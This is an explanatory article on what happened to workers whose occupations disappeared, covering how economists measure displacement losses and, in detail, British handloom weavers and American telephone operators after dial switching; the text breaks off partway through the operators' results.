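# What happened to workers whose occupations disappeared

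## What does it mean for an occupation to disappear, and how is the loss to its workers measured?

An occupation disappears when employers stop hiring for it and the last people who practised it have moved to other work, retired or died. Handloom weaving disappeared in Britain in the nineteenth century, and elevator operation in the United States in the twentieth. Economists and historians study how long the workers took to find other work, what that work paid, whether they died younger, and how their children fared.

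An occupation can shrink through displacement or attrition. Displaced workers lose their jobs because the work has gone, not because of their conduct or choice. In attrition, workers quit, retire or die and their employer does not replace them. The difference matters when measuring harm to workers, because an occupation that shrinks by attrition can lose 100,000 jobs without displacing 100,000 people.

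### Tasks, occupations and industries

People who talk about machines "taking jobs" often don't distinguish between the automation of a task, the end of an occupation and the closing of an industry, which have different causes and often harm different workers.

Most occupations combine many tasks, and a machine normally takes over only some of them. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, by the economist James Bessen (2016), gives the example of weaving. Nineteenth-century machinery removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more. The new weavers tended power looms in factories, so these figures record growth in weaving jobs even though the machinery ended handloom weaving.

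Automation's effect on employment depends heavily on demand. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen traced US textiles, steel and car making over two centuries and found that automation raised employment while buyers still wanted much more of the product, and cut it once they had enough. A machine can also eliminate an occupation whose workers never use it. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers compose pages themselves, and the number of designers grew as typesetting jobs dwindled.

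Automation alone seldom eliminates a whole occupation. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census (Quartz and others reported 270) to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. According to Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*, another 32 occupations, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because demand for the service fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because the technology they served became obsolete.

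People often cite the count of vanished occupations as reassurance, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. It includes only occupations that disappeared entirely, so one that lost most of its members but kept a few thousand counts as a survivor. There are far fewer telephone operators than there once were, for example, but the occupation never reached zero. The cause assigned to a disappearance also makes little difference to the worker. A telegraph operator whose office closed lost the job just as completely as an elevator operator whose building installed push buttons.

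Deciding whether an occupation was lost to automation is partly a matter of judgement. Bessen does not count the airline ticket kiosk as automation, reasoning that it moves work from the ticket agent to the traveller. But elevator passengers who press a button and telephone subscribers who dial have also taken over part of an operator's job. Occupations are also hard to track through the records. Statisticians fold an occupation into a broader category once it becomes too small, and Bessen had to examine by hand every 1950 title that they had renamed or merged. IPUMS, the University of Minnesota project that makes US censuses comparable with one another, warns that translating later occupations into the 1950 scheme is particularly unreliable from 1980 on. Bessen's count also covers only the United States from 1950 to 2010, so it misses handloom weavers.

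Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used language models to measure how exposed workers in each occupation were to new technology over almost two centuries. They found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently shifted demand towards occupations with higher pay and higher education requirements. This approach captures occupations that shrank without disappearing, which a count of extinct occupations misses, but it describes demand for occupations and does not follow the people who held the jobs.

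An industry can also close without any new machine, because customers leave or a government stops funding it. Workers in all its occupations then lose their jobs at once, including clerks and drivers, whose work continues unchanged elsewhere.

### Five occupations

Five cases supply most of what follows. The evidence is strongest for telephone operators and British miners, and thin for elevator operators and lamplighters.

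- Handloom weavers in Britain made cloth by hand, mostly at home. Factory power looms undercut them from about the 1820s, and few remained by the 1860s.
- In the United States, telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, brought in dialling for over half of the network. The moment when a city's exchange switched from operators to dialling is its cutover.
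- American elevator operators lost their work to push-button elevators, mostly in the decades after 1950. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but passengers took about fifty years to become comfortable with it.
- Lamplighters lit and put out gas street lamps in the towns of Europe and North America. Electric lighting ended the job piecemeal between the 1880s and the middle of the twentieth century, and some towns fitted automatic lighters to the gas lamps before that.
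- British coal miners lost their jobs when the pits closed, above all between 1985 and the mid-1990s. More than 200,000 went between 1980 and 1994, about nine-tenths of the workforce.

British coal miners lost their jobs because pits closed, not because machines replaced them. The industry had declined for decades and depended on subsidies. After a year-long strike ended in 1985, the government began to withdraw its support and the closures accelerated. Miners belong in the comparison because, like workers replaced by machines, they faced the end of all demand for their skills, and because the records on them are so good. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) follows 2,152 displaced miners through the New Earnings Survey, which covers one in a hundred employees on British payrolls. The law requires employers to complete the survey, and it identifies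 people by National Insurance number, so miners who changed employer or moved across the country stay in the data. The comparison with automation is limited because pits were often the main employer in remote places, whereas elevator operators worked in cities with many other jobs.

### Incumbents and later cohorts

The end of an occupation affects both incumbents, who already work in it when the change comes, and later cohorts, who reach working age afterwards and would otherwise have entered it.

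Workers already in an occupation have usually built up occupation-specific skill, which raises pay in that occupation and is worth little in others. They may also have a house and a family near the old job, and fewer working years left in which to recover the cost of retraining. A school-leaver who has not yet trained for the occupation loses only the option of entering it, and can train for one that is hiring.

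When an occupation disappears, the people already working in it can lose jobs even if employment does not fall among those who enter the workforce later. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that telephone operators in cities that cut over to mechanical switching were less likely than their peers elsewhere to be working at the next census, while employment among the young women who came after them did not fall. Looking only at a city's employment rate would therefore miss the operators' losses. Nor do those losses establish that younger women found no work.

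Later cohorts can also suffer losses, depending on whether other employers want to hire people like them. Feigenbaum and Gross found weaker recovery in cities that relied on manufacturing and in cities where demand was weak during the Great Depression.

### Measuring what a worker lost

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff is a poor way to measure the loss, because pay would have changed anyway. Suppose a man earned 300 a week, lost his job and found another at 200, while the pay of similar men who kept their jobs rose from 300 to 330 over the same period. He has lost 130 a week, since 330 is the best estimate of what he would otherwise have earned. The men who kept their jobs are the control group. The earnings loss is the gap in pay between displaced workers and the control group as a share of earlier pay, here 130 out of 300, or 43 percent.

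Economists repeat the comparison for each year, from several years before the job loss to as late as the records allow. The early years act as a check, because if the two groups' pay diverged before the layoffs, either the groups were poorly matched or the employer's troubles were already lowering pay.

When an occupation disappears, few workers keep their jobs to serve as a control group. Hardly any British miners did, so Rud and colleagues matched each displaced miner to a manual worker in manufacturing by age, pay, hours and county. Telephone operators are easier to study because AT&T's regional companies converted cities to dial service at different dates, sometimes years apart for similar neighbouring towns. Operators in cities not yet converted show what would have happened without dial service.

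Unemployment figures can understate the loss, because many people who lose an occupation late in life never register as jobless. Hidden unemployment, in which records list people without work as sick or retired, was widespread in the British coalfields. Measures based on earnings include these people, provided that the researcher records zero earnings for each year without pay instead of dropping the person from the data.

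A run of yearly losses is awkward to compare with another run of a different shape, so economists add them up. They give later years less weight, since money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. The result is the discounted loss, expressed in years of former pay. At the usual rate of 5 percent a year the formula is:

Discounted loss = sum over years k = 1, 2, 3 … of (loss in year k) ÷ 1.05^(k−1)

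Each year's loss is a fraction of former annual pay, discounted at 5 percent a year. The first year's loss has a weight of 1, the second year's 1 ÷ 1.05, or 0.952, and the third year's 1 ÷ 1.05², or 0.907. A worker who loses half of former pay for three years and then recovers completely has lost 0.5 × (1 + 0.952 + 0.907), or about 1.43 years' pay.

A small loss that lasts for many years can add up to as much as a large temporary one. A worker who earns 11 percent less than the control group for twenty years loses about 1.44 years' pay by the same formula. Someone who never earned again would lose about 13.1 years' pay over twenty years and 10.9 over fifteen. Because this maximum depends on the period covered, two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same number of years.

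### The yardstick: an ordinary mass layoff

Most displaced workers lose a job in an occupation that still exists, and their losses give a baseline for judging the losses of workers whose occupations disappear. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated these baseline losses for the United States from Social Security earnings records for 1974 to 2008. Their displaced workers are men aged 50 or younger, with at least three years in the job, who left an employer of 50 or more people while its workforce was shrinking by at least 30 percent. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and for the next two.

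Over twenty years, laid-off men lost an average of 1.71 years of their former pay in discounted terms, about 12 percent of what they would otherwise have earned. Women lost 1.5 years of pay. Men laid off in an expansion earned 25 percent less than the control group in the first year and were still about 10 percent behind a decade or two later. Men laid off in a recession earned 39 percent less in the first year and remained 15 to 20 percent behind. The discounted loss was 1.06 years of former pay for men laid off when unemployment was below 5 percent, and 2.82 years for those laid off when it was 8 percent or more.

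The estimated losses could be too large if firms lay off their weaker workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. The statistical model allows for permanent differences between individuals and for different rates of pay growth among high and low earners, but it could still miss workers whose earnings were about to fall. Davis and von Wachter cite an earlier check on the same kind of records, which compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at firms without them and found very similar losses. The choice of control group matters more. Adding people who quit or lost jobs in smaller layoffs to that group cuts the estimated loss by about a quarter, because their earnings suffer too. The estimates for the second decade after a layoff are also partly extrapolated, because the records end before men laid off in the 1990s had completed it.

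A loss of 1.7 years' pay is a fair estimate for an ordinary layoff, though the range around it is wide. It probably understates the loss when an occupation disappears. A laid-off machinist can look for another machinist's job, and Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers who quickly found stable work in their old industry earned significantly more than the rest. Workers whose occupation has disappeared don't have that option. The miners lost between four and six years' pay over fifteen years, whereas the 1.7 figure covers twenty.

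### When nobody recorded the pay

Payroll records of this quality are recent. For earlier occupations, researchers rely on censuses, especially linked censuses, which follow the same person from one census to the next. These can show whether a woman who was an operator in 1920 was working in 1930, in what occupation, and whether she had married.

Two censuses ten years apart don't show what happened to a worker in between. Someone who spent three years unemployed and then found a good job looks the same as someone who moved straight into one. People who died or emigrated drop out of the data, and researchers often can't distinguish them from people who are just hard to find. Women are especially hard to find because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had compiled on a genealogy website to find them, but could still follow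 only about one telephone operator in six. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss, which corrects for differences in age or birthplace but not for traits the census never recorded.

The US census did not ask about wages until 1940, so historians often use an occupation score, the typical income in a person's occupation, in place of that person's own pay. The IPUMS version gives each occupation the median income of everyone who held it in 1950 and uses that value for every census year. A fall in the score is reasonable evidence that someone moved to a worse-paid kind of work. But the score does not show what a particular worker earned, and because the median covers men and women together, it can be far from a woman's actual pay. It also keeps occupations in their 1950 ranking for every year. Such scores tend to understate gaps between groups and sometimes reverse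 them.

The most serious flaw of occupation-based scores is that they do not change when a worker stays in an occupation whose pay collapses, as happened to thousands of British handloom weavers.

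## Why did handloom weavers stay in the trade while their pay collapsed?

British cotton weavers kept their occupation for decades while losing most of their pay. In 1806 a hand weaver earned about 20 shillings a week, roughly twice what a cotton factory worker earned. By 1820 hand weaving paid just over 8 shillings, a fifth less than factory work, yet the trade had gained 56,000 people since 1806. The number of hand weavers did not fall until the 1830s.

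*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) takes these figures from estimates that G. H. Wood published in 1910. The evidence is good on the direction and rough size of the fall in pay. It is much weaker on what happened to individuals, because Wood's estimates give the number of people still weaving and their average pay but do not follow anyone who left.

### From yarn boom to power loom

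Cotton cloth is made by spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn on a loom. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. With the machines of about 1795, it took 300. Nobody had yet built a loom that could compete with a hand weaver, so people working at home, including many former hand spinners, wove the cheap yarn by hand. The number of cotton weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 in 1801.

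A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid the weaver by the piece. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates a weaver's earnings as whatever was left over:

Weekly pay = (price of a piece of cloth − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

Handloom weavers were well paid while cloth sold well and weavers were scarce. Allen estimates that at the height of the boom they earned two or three times a labourer's pay. But the trade was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so high pay drew in more weavers. *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers* (Murray, 1976) cites a contemporary figure of 50,000 cotton workers in Scotland in 1803, six times the number of weavers in 1792. Many of them had woven linen before.

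The power loom took much longer to arrive than the spinning machines. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing of machinery, patented one in the mid-1780s and spent about £30,000 without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute after allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It was still profitable because mills ran 12 to 14 hours a day, hired women for less than male hand weavers earned, and used a new machine to prepare the yarn in advance, which let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms. Power looms matched the hand weaver's speed by about 1820 and were three times as fast by 1860.

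The table gives Wood's estimates for the British cotton trade, along with counts of power looms that seem to come from parliamentary inquiries. Pay is in shillings (s) and old pence (d), with twelve pence to the shilling. A dash means there is no estimate.

| Year | Hand weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | almost none | – | – |
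| 1801 | 164,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 20s 0d |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – | 6s 3d (1830) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – | – |

### How much pay fell

Prices did not fall enough to offset much of the drop in pay. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and that by then it was about a quarter of its level in the best years before 1800. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's pay could buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

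People have misquoted that average from the start. In an 1835 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *Hand Loom Weavers*, the Scottish MP John Maxwell said that a weaver's wage had bought 281 pounds of flour in 1797. The committee's figure for flour was 100 pounds. The average is so high because it includes potatoes, which were cheap.

Historians broadly agree on how low pay fell but not on how high it had been. Wood puts the peak at 20 shillings in 1806, while Maxwell's witness remembered 26 or 27 in 1797. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* gives up to 23 shillings at the start of the century, and Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*, a local history of Blackburn, gives 40 shillings in 1805. Nearly all the estimates for the later 1820s and early 1830s lie between 4s 6d and 8 shillings. The fall was somewhere between two-thirds and five-sixths, depending mostly on the starting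 point.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Output varied from weaver to weaver, and some of the higher figures probably describe the best workers. Others cover whole households. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833, of which more than 4 shillings went on loom repairs and similar costs. Weekly figures also understate the fall in hourly pay. By contemporary accounts, weavers worked four days a week in the boom, and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

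The sources also disagree on when pay fell, which matters more for explaining why it fell. On Wood's figures, 85 percent of the fall between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Muslin piece rates at Bolton were already dropping after 1800. Allen dates the good years to 1793–1814 and the collapse to the 1820s.

### Too many weavers, or the machine?

One explanation is that the boom drew in more people than the trade could support. Davies Giddy, an MP, argued this in the Commons in May 1808, when hardly any mills used power looms. According to Hansard, he said the weavers were in distress because wages had once been too high and had attracted too many people. Other speakers in the debate blamed the war with France, which had closed export markets. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, argues that machinery could not have caused the distress of 1813 because the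 power loom was still in its infancy. It also cites a Bolton witness who said in 1808 that new small manufacturers were selling cloth in London for less than it had cost them, and that established ones cut their weavers' rates to compete.

The dates fit this explanation well until 1820. If each of the 14,150 power looms then in use ran at a hand weaver's speed for 72 hours a week, and a hand weaver worked the 47.5 hours that Allen assumes, the power looms would have done the work of about 21,000 hand weavers, or 9 percent of the trade. The fall in Bolton muslin rates is even harder to attribute to power looms. It began when Horrocks had about 50 looms running, and power looms of the next two decades wove only coarse and medium cloth.

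The argument that machines drove down weavers' pay depends on how manufacturers set that pay. They gave the weaver what was left of the cloth's price after yarn and other costs, so a small fall in the price took a large share of the weaver's income. By Allen's figures, a piece of standard cotton cloth sold for 279 pence in 1800–14, of which yarn cost 189. If the price had been 249 pence, about 11 percent lower, a good weaver would have earned no more than a building labourer. Mills could therefore hurt hand weavers by selling the same cloth a little more cheaply, even without taking most of the market.

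This mechanism explains weavers' low pay after 1820 much better than oversupply does. If there had just been too many weavers, pay should have recovered when trade revived. But power looms spread fastest in 1824 and 1825, and in both years a family near Colne earned about 19 shillings, less than in 1820. In a Commons debate of the 1830s, reported by Hansard, a speaker complained that weavers had more than enough work and still earned only 5 or 6 shillings a week. If mills were setting the price of cloth, we would expect pay to be low even when work was plentiful.

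The most plausible explanation is that overcrowding and lost export markets caused most of the fall in pay before 1820, and that the power loom then prevented a recovery and ended the trade. The House of Commons Select Committee on Emigration gave a similar account in an 1827 report, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*. It said the growing cotton trade had at first absorbed nearly all the displaced weavers, but then a slump arrived while power looms were spreading. The committee saw little hope that better trade would bring the work back.

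Allen argues that the two causes were linked because weavers' high pay made the power loom worth developing. He estimates that at the cloth prices of 1800–14, a power loom making 38 passes a minute would earn a 15 percent return, close to what Horrocks's machine achieved. If weavers had earned only a labourer's pay, the loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute, a speed Allen thinks inventors might never have paid to reach. Evidence from the Ulster linen industry supports this. Power looms could weave linen after minor changes, but Irish weavers' pay was so low that manufacturers kept using hand looms through the 1840s. They began to switch in the 1850s, once the Famine had reduced the workforce and pushed up wages.

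### Why weavers stayed

Most handloom weavers were never dismissed, but earned a little less each year. A manufacturer who wanted to pay less could lower the piece rate, and a weaver who owned a loom could accept the new rate and weave more cloth to make up the difference. The extra cloth added to the glut, as one MP pointed out in the 1835 debate. Mill owners in Blackburn kept some hand weavers on alongside their power looms and laid them off first when trade was bad.

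Pay also recovered often enough to give weavers hope. After years of decline, family earnings near Colne rose by about a fifth in 1821, then fell again.

The mills had too few jobs to take in all the handloom weavers. The number of factory weavers grew by 64,000 between 1820 and 1833. Even if hand weavers had taken every new job, about three-quarters of the 240,000 hand weavers would still have been at their looms. In practice the mills preferred women and young people, whom they could pay less and control more easily. John Bowring, an MP who opposed wage regulation, told the Commons in 1835 that hand weavers were already half-trained for the power loom, yet mills short of workers had been hiring migrants from farming districts.

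Other jobs paid better, but weavers had difficulty getting hired. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce estimates that a builder's labourer earned about 27 pence a day in the 1820s and a farm worker about 22. In 1830 a hand weaver earned about 12½ pence a day over a six-day week. Maxwell said that unions in other trades kept weavers out because they feared their own pay would fall to the same level, and that farming districts already had more workers than they needed. He was arguing the weavers' case, so he had reason to stress the obstacles, but the 1827 committee had also found most other kinds of work full. In 1826 several hundred weavers in Belfast took work breaking stones for 10 pence a day, which was hardly more than weaving paid at the time.

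Some weavers also risked losing their farms if they left the trade. In the Lancashire countryside, many rented a few acres and relied on the loom to help pay a high rent.

Starting again was hardest for older weavers, who stayed while younger people took other work. W. E. Hickson, who investigated handloom weaving for a royal commission, reported in 1840 that young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He thought the old deserved the most pity. They had stayed "in hope of better times" and by then had poor sight, weak limbs and no children at home to help.

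Historians have also stressed the weavers' independence. A weaver at home chose when to work and had the family around the loom, whereas a mill worker worked the employer's hours under supervision. E. P. Thompson thought weavers saw entering a mill as a fall in status, and David Landes attributed the trade's slow decline partly to men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the answer but give more weight to the lack of other work.

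Handloom weavers may have stayed in the trade because they valued their independence or because the mills had too few openings for them. The figures cannot fully separate these explanations, because they count both men who refused mill work and men whom the mills turned away as hand weavers. The evidence from the 1830s favours the lack of openings. Between 1831 and 1839, cotton factory employment grew by 72,000 while the number of hand weavers fell by 105,000. If weavers had stayed mainly to keep their independence, the growth of the mills should have made little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because continued low pay may also have led people who disliked the mills to accept work there.

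### Where hand weaving lasted

The decline was much faster in plain cotton than in other cloth because power looms suited long runs of a standard fabric. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, it was still doubtful in 1840 whether a machine could ever weave goods that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. A government investigator noted in 1839 that power looms could have woven many other fabrics, which stayed with hand weavers only because they worked so cheaply.

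Scotland had about 85,000 working hand looms in 1838, and only a little over half wove cotton. In some districts the number of looms was still growing. Dunfermline, which made patterned table linen, had about 1,800 looms in 1822 and 3,700 in 1837. In the woollen towns of the Scottish Borders, the number rose from 630 in 1828 to 782 in 1838.

A surviving trade did not necessarily pay well. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how silk and linen weaving were also easy to enter and became overcrowded. Silk weavers in Coventry violently resisted power looms in 1831. In the west of Scotland, cotton weavers also faced competition from Irish migrants. Wool weavers were generally better off, except in the West of England, which was losing its cloth trade to Yorkshire.

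### Petitions and refusals

Weavers spent about thirty years asking Parliament to support their piece rates. An early law letting weavers and employers take disputes to arbitration failed, as did an amended version passed in 1804. In May 1808 George Rose, a senior MP, proposed a minimum rate for the places that had petitioned, though he told the Commons he did not believe in the principle. Almost every speaker opposed him, mostly arguing that employers would discharge the slower weavers, and he withdrew the proposal. Hansard records that when cotton workers in Lancashire petitioned again in 1809, the Commons left the petition on the table.

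In 1811 a committee considered further petitions from Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and other towns. Its report, *On Petition of Several Weavers* in Hansard, rejected both wage regulation and money from public funds, which the committee said would raise unlimited expectations. About 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, when organising a strike was a crime, and the authorities jailed strikers. Parliament gave up regulating wages at about the same time.

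Distress became acute again in the slump of the mid-1820s. Turner writes that more than three-quarters of Blackburn's hand weavers were out of work and that 76 people entered the town's workhouse in one week of April 1826, the month of a weavers' uprising in east Lancashire. As a remedy, the 1827 committee wanted £75,000 to settle just over 1,200 families in North America. The trade had about 240,000 workers.

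The weavers' best chance of getting help came in the 1830s. In 1834 Bolton sent Parliament a petition with 10,000 signatures, and Hansard records separate petitions from the town's magistrates and clergy and from 45 manufacturers. A select committee sat in 1834 and 1835. It blamed the fall in pay on machinery, war taxes, changes in the currency, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition among manufacturers working on thin profits. It recommended regulating piece rates.

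In 1835 Maxwell asked for leave to bring in a bill on those lines, and the Commons refused by 129 votes to 41. Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, argued that no government could fix wages and that trying would hurt the weavers most. Bowring pointed to Lyons, where weavers and manufacturers had agreed on a tariff of rates that broke down within a week and led to an armed rising. On the other side, one MP pointed out that Parliament already kept up the price of corn. Another asked Parliament to give the weavers as much as the £20 million it had recently voted to compensate West Indian slave owners.

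Opponents of a minimum rate were probably right about it by 1835. Many hand weavers kept their work only because they were cheaper than the mills, and a legal minimum high enough to help them would have sent more of that work to power looms. The objection was weaker in 1808, when almost no mill was ready to take over, although a minimum would then have needed some limit on new entrants. Neither argument justified refusing money to help weavers leave the trade.

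A royal commission followed in 1837. According to History of Information, the economist Nassau Senior completed its final report in 1841, by which time the number of cotton hand weavers had fallen by almost half from its peak. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* concludes that the only useful help was help in leaving the trade, and that charity, not government, should provide it.

### How long the adjustment took

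Handloom weaving had nearly disappeared about fifty years after pay began to fall. In Wood's figures, pay fell by more than two-thirds from 1806 to 1831, while the number of weavers rose and then levelled off. The number then fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 23,000 in 1856.

The estimated length of the decline depends on the dates chosen. It is 36 years from Allen's date of 1814 to 1850, when one weaver in six remained, and about 62 years from the first drop in Bolton muslin rates, about 1800, to 1862, when 3,000 weavers were left. A boy who took up the loom at fifteen in 1800 would have been 50 when Maxwell was defeated and 65 in 1850.

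Between 1831 and 1856 the number of hand weavers fell by about 9 percent a year, too quickly for deaths and retirements alone to explain. If people worked for forty years and nobody replaced those who stopped, a trade with an even spread of ages would lose about 2.5 percent of its original members each year. Hand weavers were older than average by then, which would raise the figure, but probably not enough to account for the fall. Many must have found other work, and the surviving estimates do not show what it paid.

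## What happened to telephone operators when switching became automatic?

Nobody recorded what became of individual handloom weavers who left the trade, but researchers can find thousands of the same American telephone operators in successive censuses. When a city switched to dialling, operators over 25 lost the most. Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. The evidence is strong on whether these women worked and in what occupation, but weak on what they earned.

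### The job and who held it

A telephone exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, each with a line running to a switchboard. When a light signalled a waiting caller, the operator took the request and plugged in a wire to join the two lines. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe how larger cities divided this work between two operators. One took the request and passed it to the other, who rang the destination. At busy times the first handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number.

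The first operators were mostly male, but AT&T soon decided that young women suited the work better, and by 1910 they held nearly all the jobs. According to a 1946 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, companies wanted high school graduates, not much over 18, who lived at home or with close relatives. Applicants also needed good eyesight, a pleasing voice, legible handwriting and patience with irritable customers. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

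The work was fast and tiring, but it paid about as well as typing, and former operators preferred it to factory work. Few stayed long, and AT&T memos reported turnover of up to 40 percent a year. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, because of this turnover, nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 held the job at some point. A smaller group, mostly older, made a career of it.

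### How dialling replaced the operator

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. He allegedly suspected the local operator, a competitor's wife, of redirecting his calls. *The Dial Telephone and Unemployment* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1932) explains how an exchange with a hundred lines worked. A caller who wanted number 63 dialled 6, and the electrical signal lifted a metal shaft to the sixth row of contacts. Dialling 3 turned the shaft to the third contact in that row, which was connected to telephone 63. If the line was free, the telephone rang. Bigger exchanges needed extra switches to select the right group of a hundred lines.

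Preparing a city for dialling took two or three years, though the changeover took only a few minutes. Exchanges often needed extra operators during the preparations and far fewer afterwards. The machines connected only local calls at first, so companies kept operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies.

The bureau compared staffing before and after the change at 20 exchanges and companies. Full conversion normally eliminated about two-thirds of the operator jobs that manual service would have required. The loss exceeded 90 percent at three companies that left most or all of their long-distance calls to another firm. One exchange had 288 operators in 1925 and 124 in 1930, when 98 percent of its telephones had dials. Calls had risen by a fifth, so the bureau estimated that a manual exchange would have needed 345 operators and that the exchange had lost 221 jobs. Hiring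 stopped almost at once, and the number of trainees fell from 74 in 1925 to one in 1927.

These local losses did not show in the national figures for decades, because Americans were making many more calls. AT&T's regional companies employed 118,000 operators in 1921 and 162,000 in 1929, while the number of calls rose by 79 percent. In 1930 they had 144,000, and the bureau calculated that they would have needed 69,000 more if each operator had still handled only as many calls as in 1921. Dialling accounts for only part of that gap, because operators at manual switchboards had also become faster. Telling them to stop repeating every number back to the caller raised their output at busy times by about 10 percent. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an engineering history page, the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, when most Bell telephones already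 had dials.

### Why the change took ninety years

Strowger offered his invention to the Bell System, as AT&T and its regional companies were known. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Bell did not reply. Its managers valued the flexibility and attention of human operators, and thought dialling pushed work onto the customer. Independent telephone companies adopted the switches instead, the first in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile savings. Its engineers did not recommend dialling until 1917, and then only for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

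AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. A speaker at congressional hearings around 1940 feared that the service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. The last operators to connect local calls for AT&T worked on Santa Catalina Island, off California, until June 1978.

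Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early part of the delay to the many other tasks that depended on the operator. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but nobody could enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T solved this by putting letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. The company also needed new handsets and directories, another way to time and bill calls, and sometimes new buildings. It had to teach customers to dial, which it did through newspapers, cinema previews and demonstrations. State regulators had to approve any change in prices.

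Those obstacles explain why AT&T started late, but it then took almost sixty years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow pace to the size of local markets. A network with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so a town with 100 subscribers has 4,950 and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. As a city grew, its operators had to reach more switchboard positions and pass calls through more operators, so the number of operators rose faster than the number of subscribers. Dialling therefore saved the most in large cities and very little in small towns. AT&T extended it as the equipment improved and towns grew. The Depression slowed the work, and wartime limits on copper stopped it.

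Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T was slow to automate because it was a regulated monopoly. Such a firm can have little reason to cut costs, but regulators based AT&T's permitted profit on its capital, so buying machinery gave the company grounds to ask for higher prices.

### Tracing the women

For their 2024 study, Feigenbaum and Gross collected cutover dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these cities usually converted all their telephones at once. A cutover had taken place in 261 of them by 1940.

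Comparing these 261 cities with the rest would mislead if AT&T had chosen places where displaced women could easily find other work. Population predicted a cutover far better than anything else the economists measured, and employment had been moving in the same way in cities of similar size with and without one. Some of the timing looks close to arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

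The linked census contains 16,253 operators whom the economists followed from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 whom they followed from 1930 to 1940. For about three-quarters of the operators they also found a control group of working women in the same census district, an area of roughly 1,000 residents. These neighbours were within five years of the operator's age and matched her in race, marital status, whether she had children, and whether she and her parents had been born in the United States. The estimate then takes two subtractions:

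Effect of a cutover = (operators − neighbours, in cities with a cutover) − (operators − neighbours, in cities without one)

Comparing operators with their neighbours removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump. Subtracting the gap between operators and neighbours in other cities removes whatever normally happened to operators. This is important because most young women left paid work within a few years anyway. Only 41 percent of the women in the sample, including both operators and neighbours, were working at the next census.

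### What operators lost

In cities that did not cut over to automatic switching, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as telephone operators ten years later. In cities that did, the gap was 16 points. A cutover therefore made an operator 8 points less likely to still have the job at the next census, a drop of about a third. The proportional drop was similar at every age, but for women aged 26 or over it amounted to 12 to 14 points, because they were far more likely to stay without a cutover.

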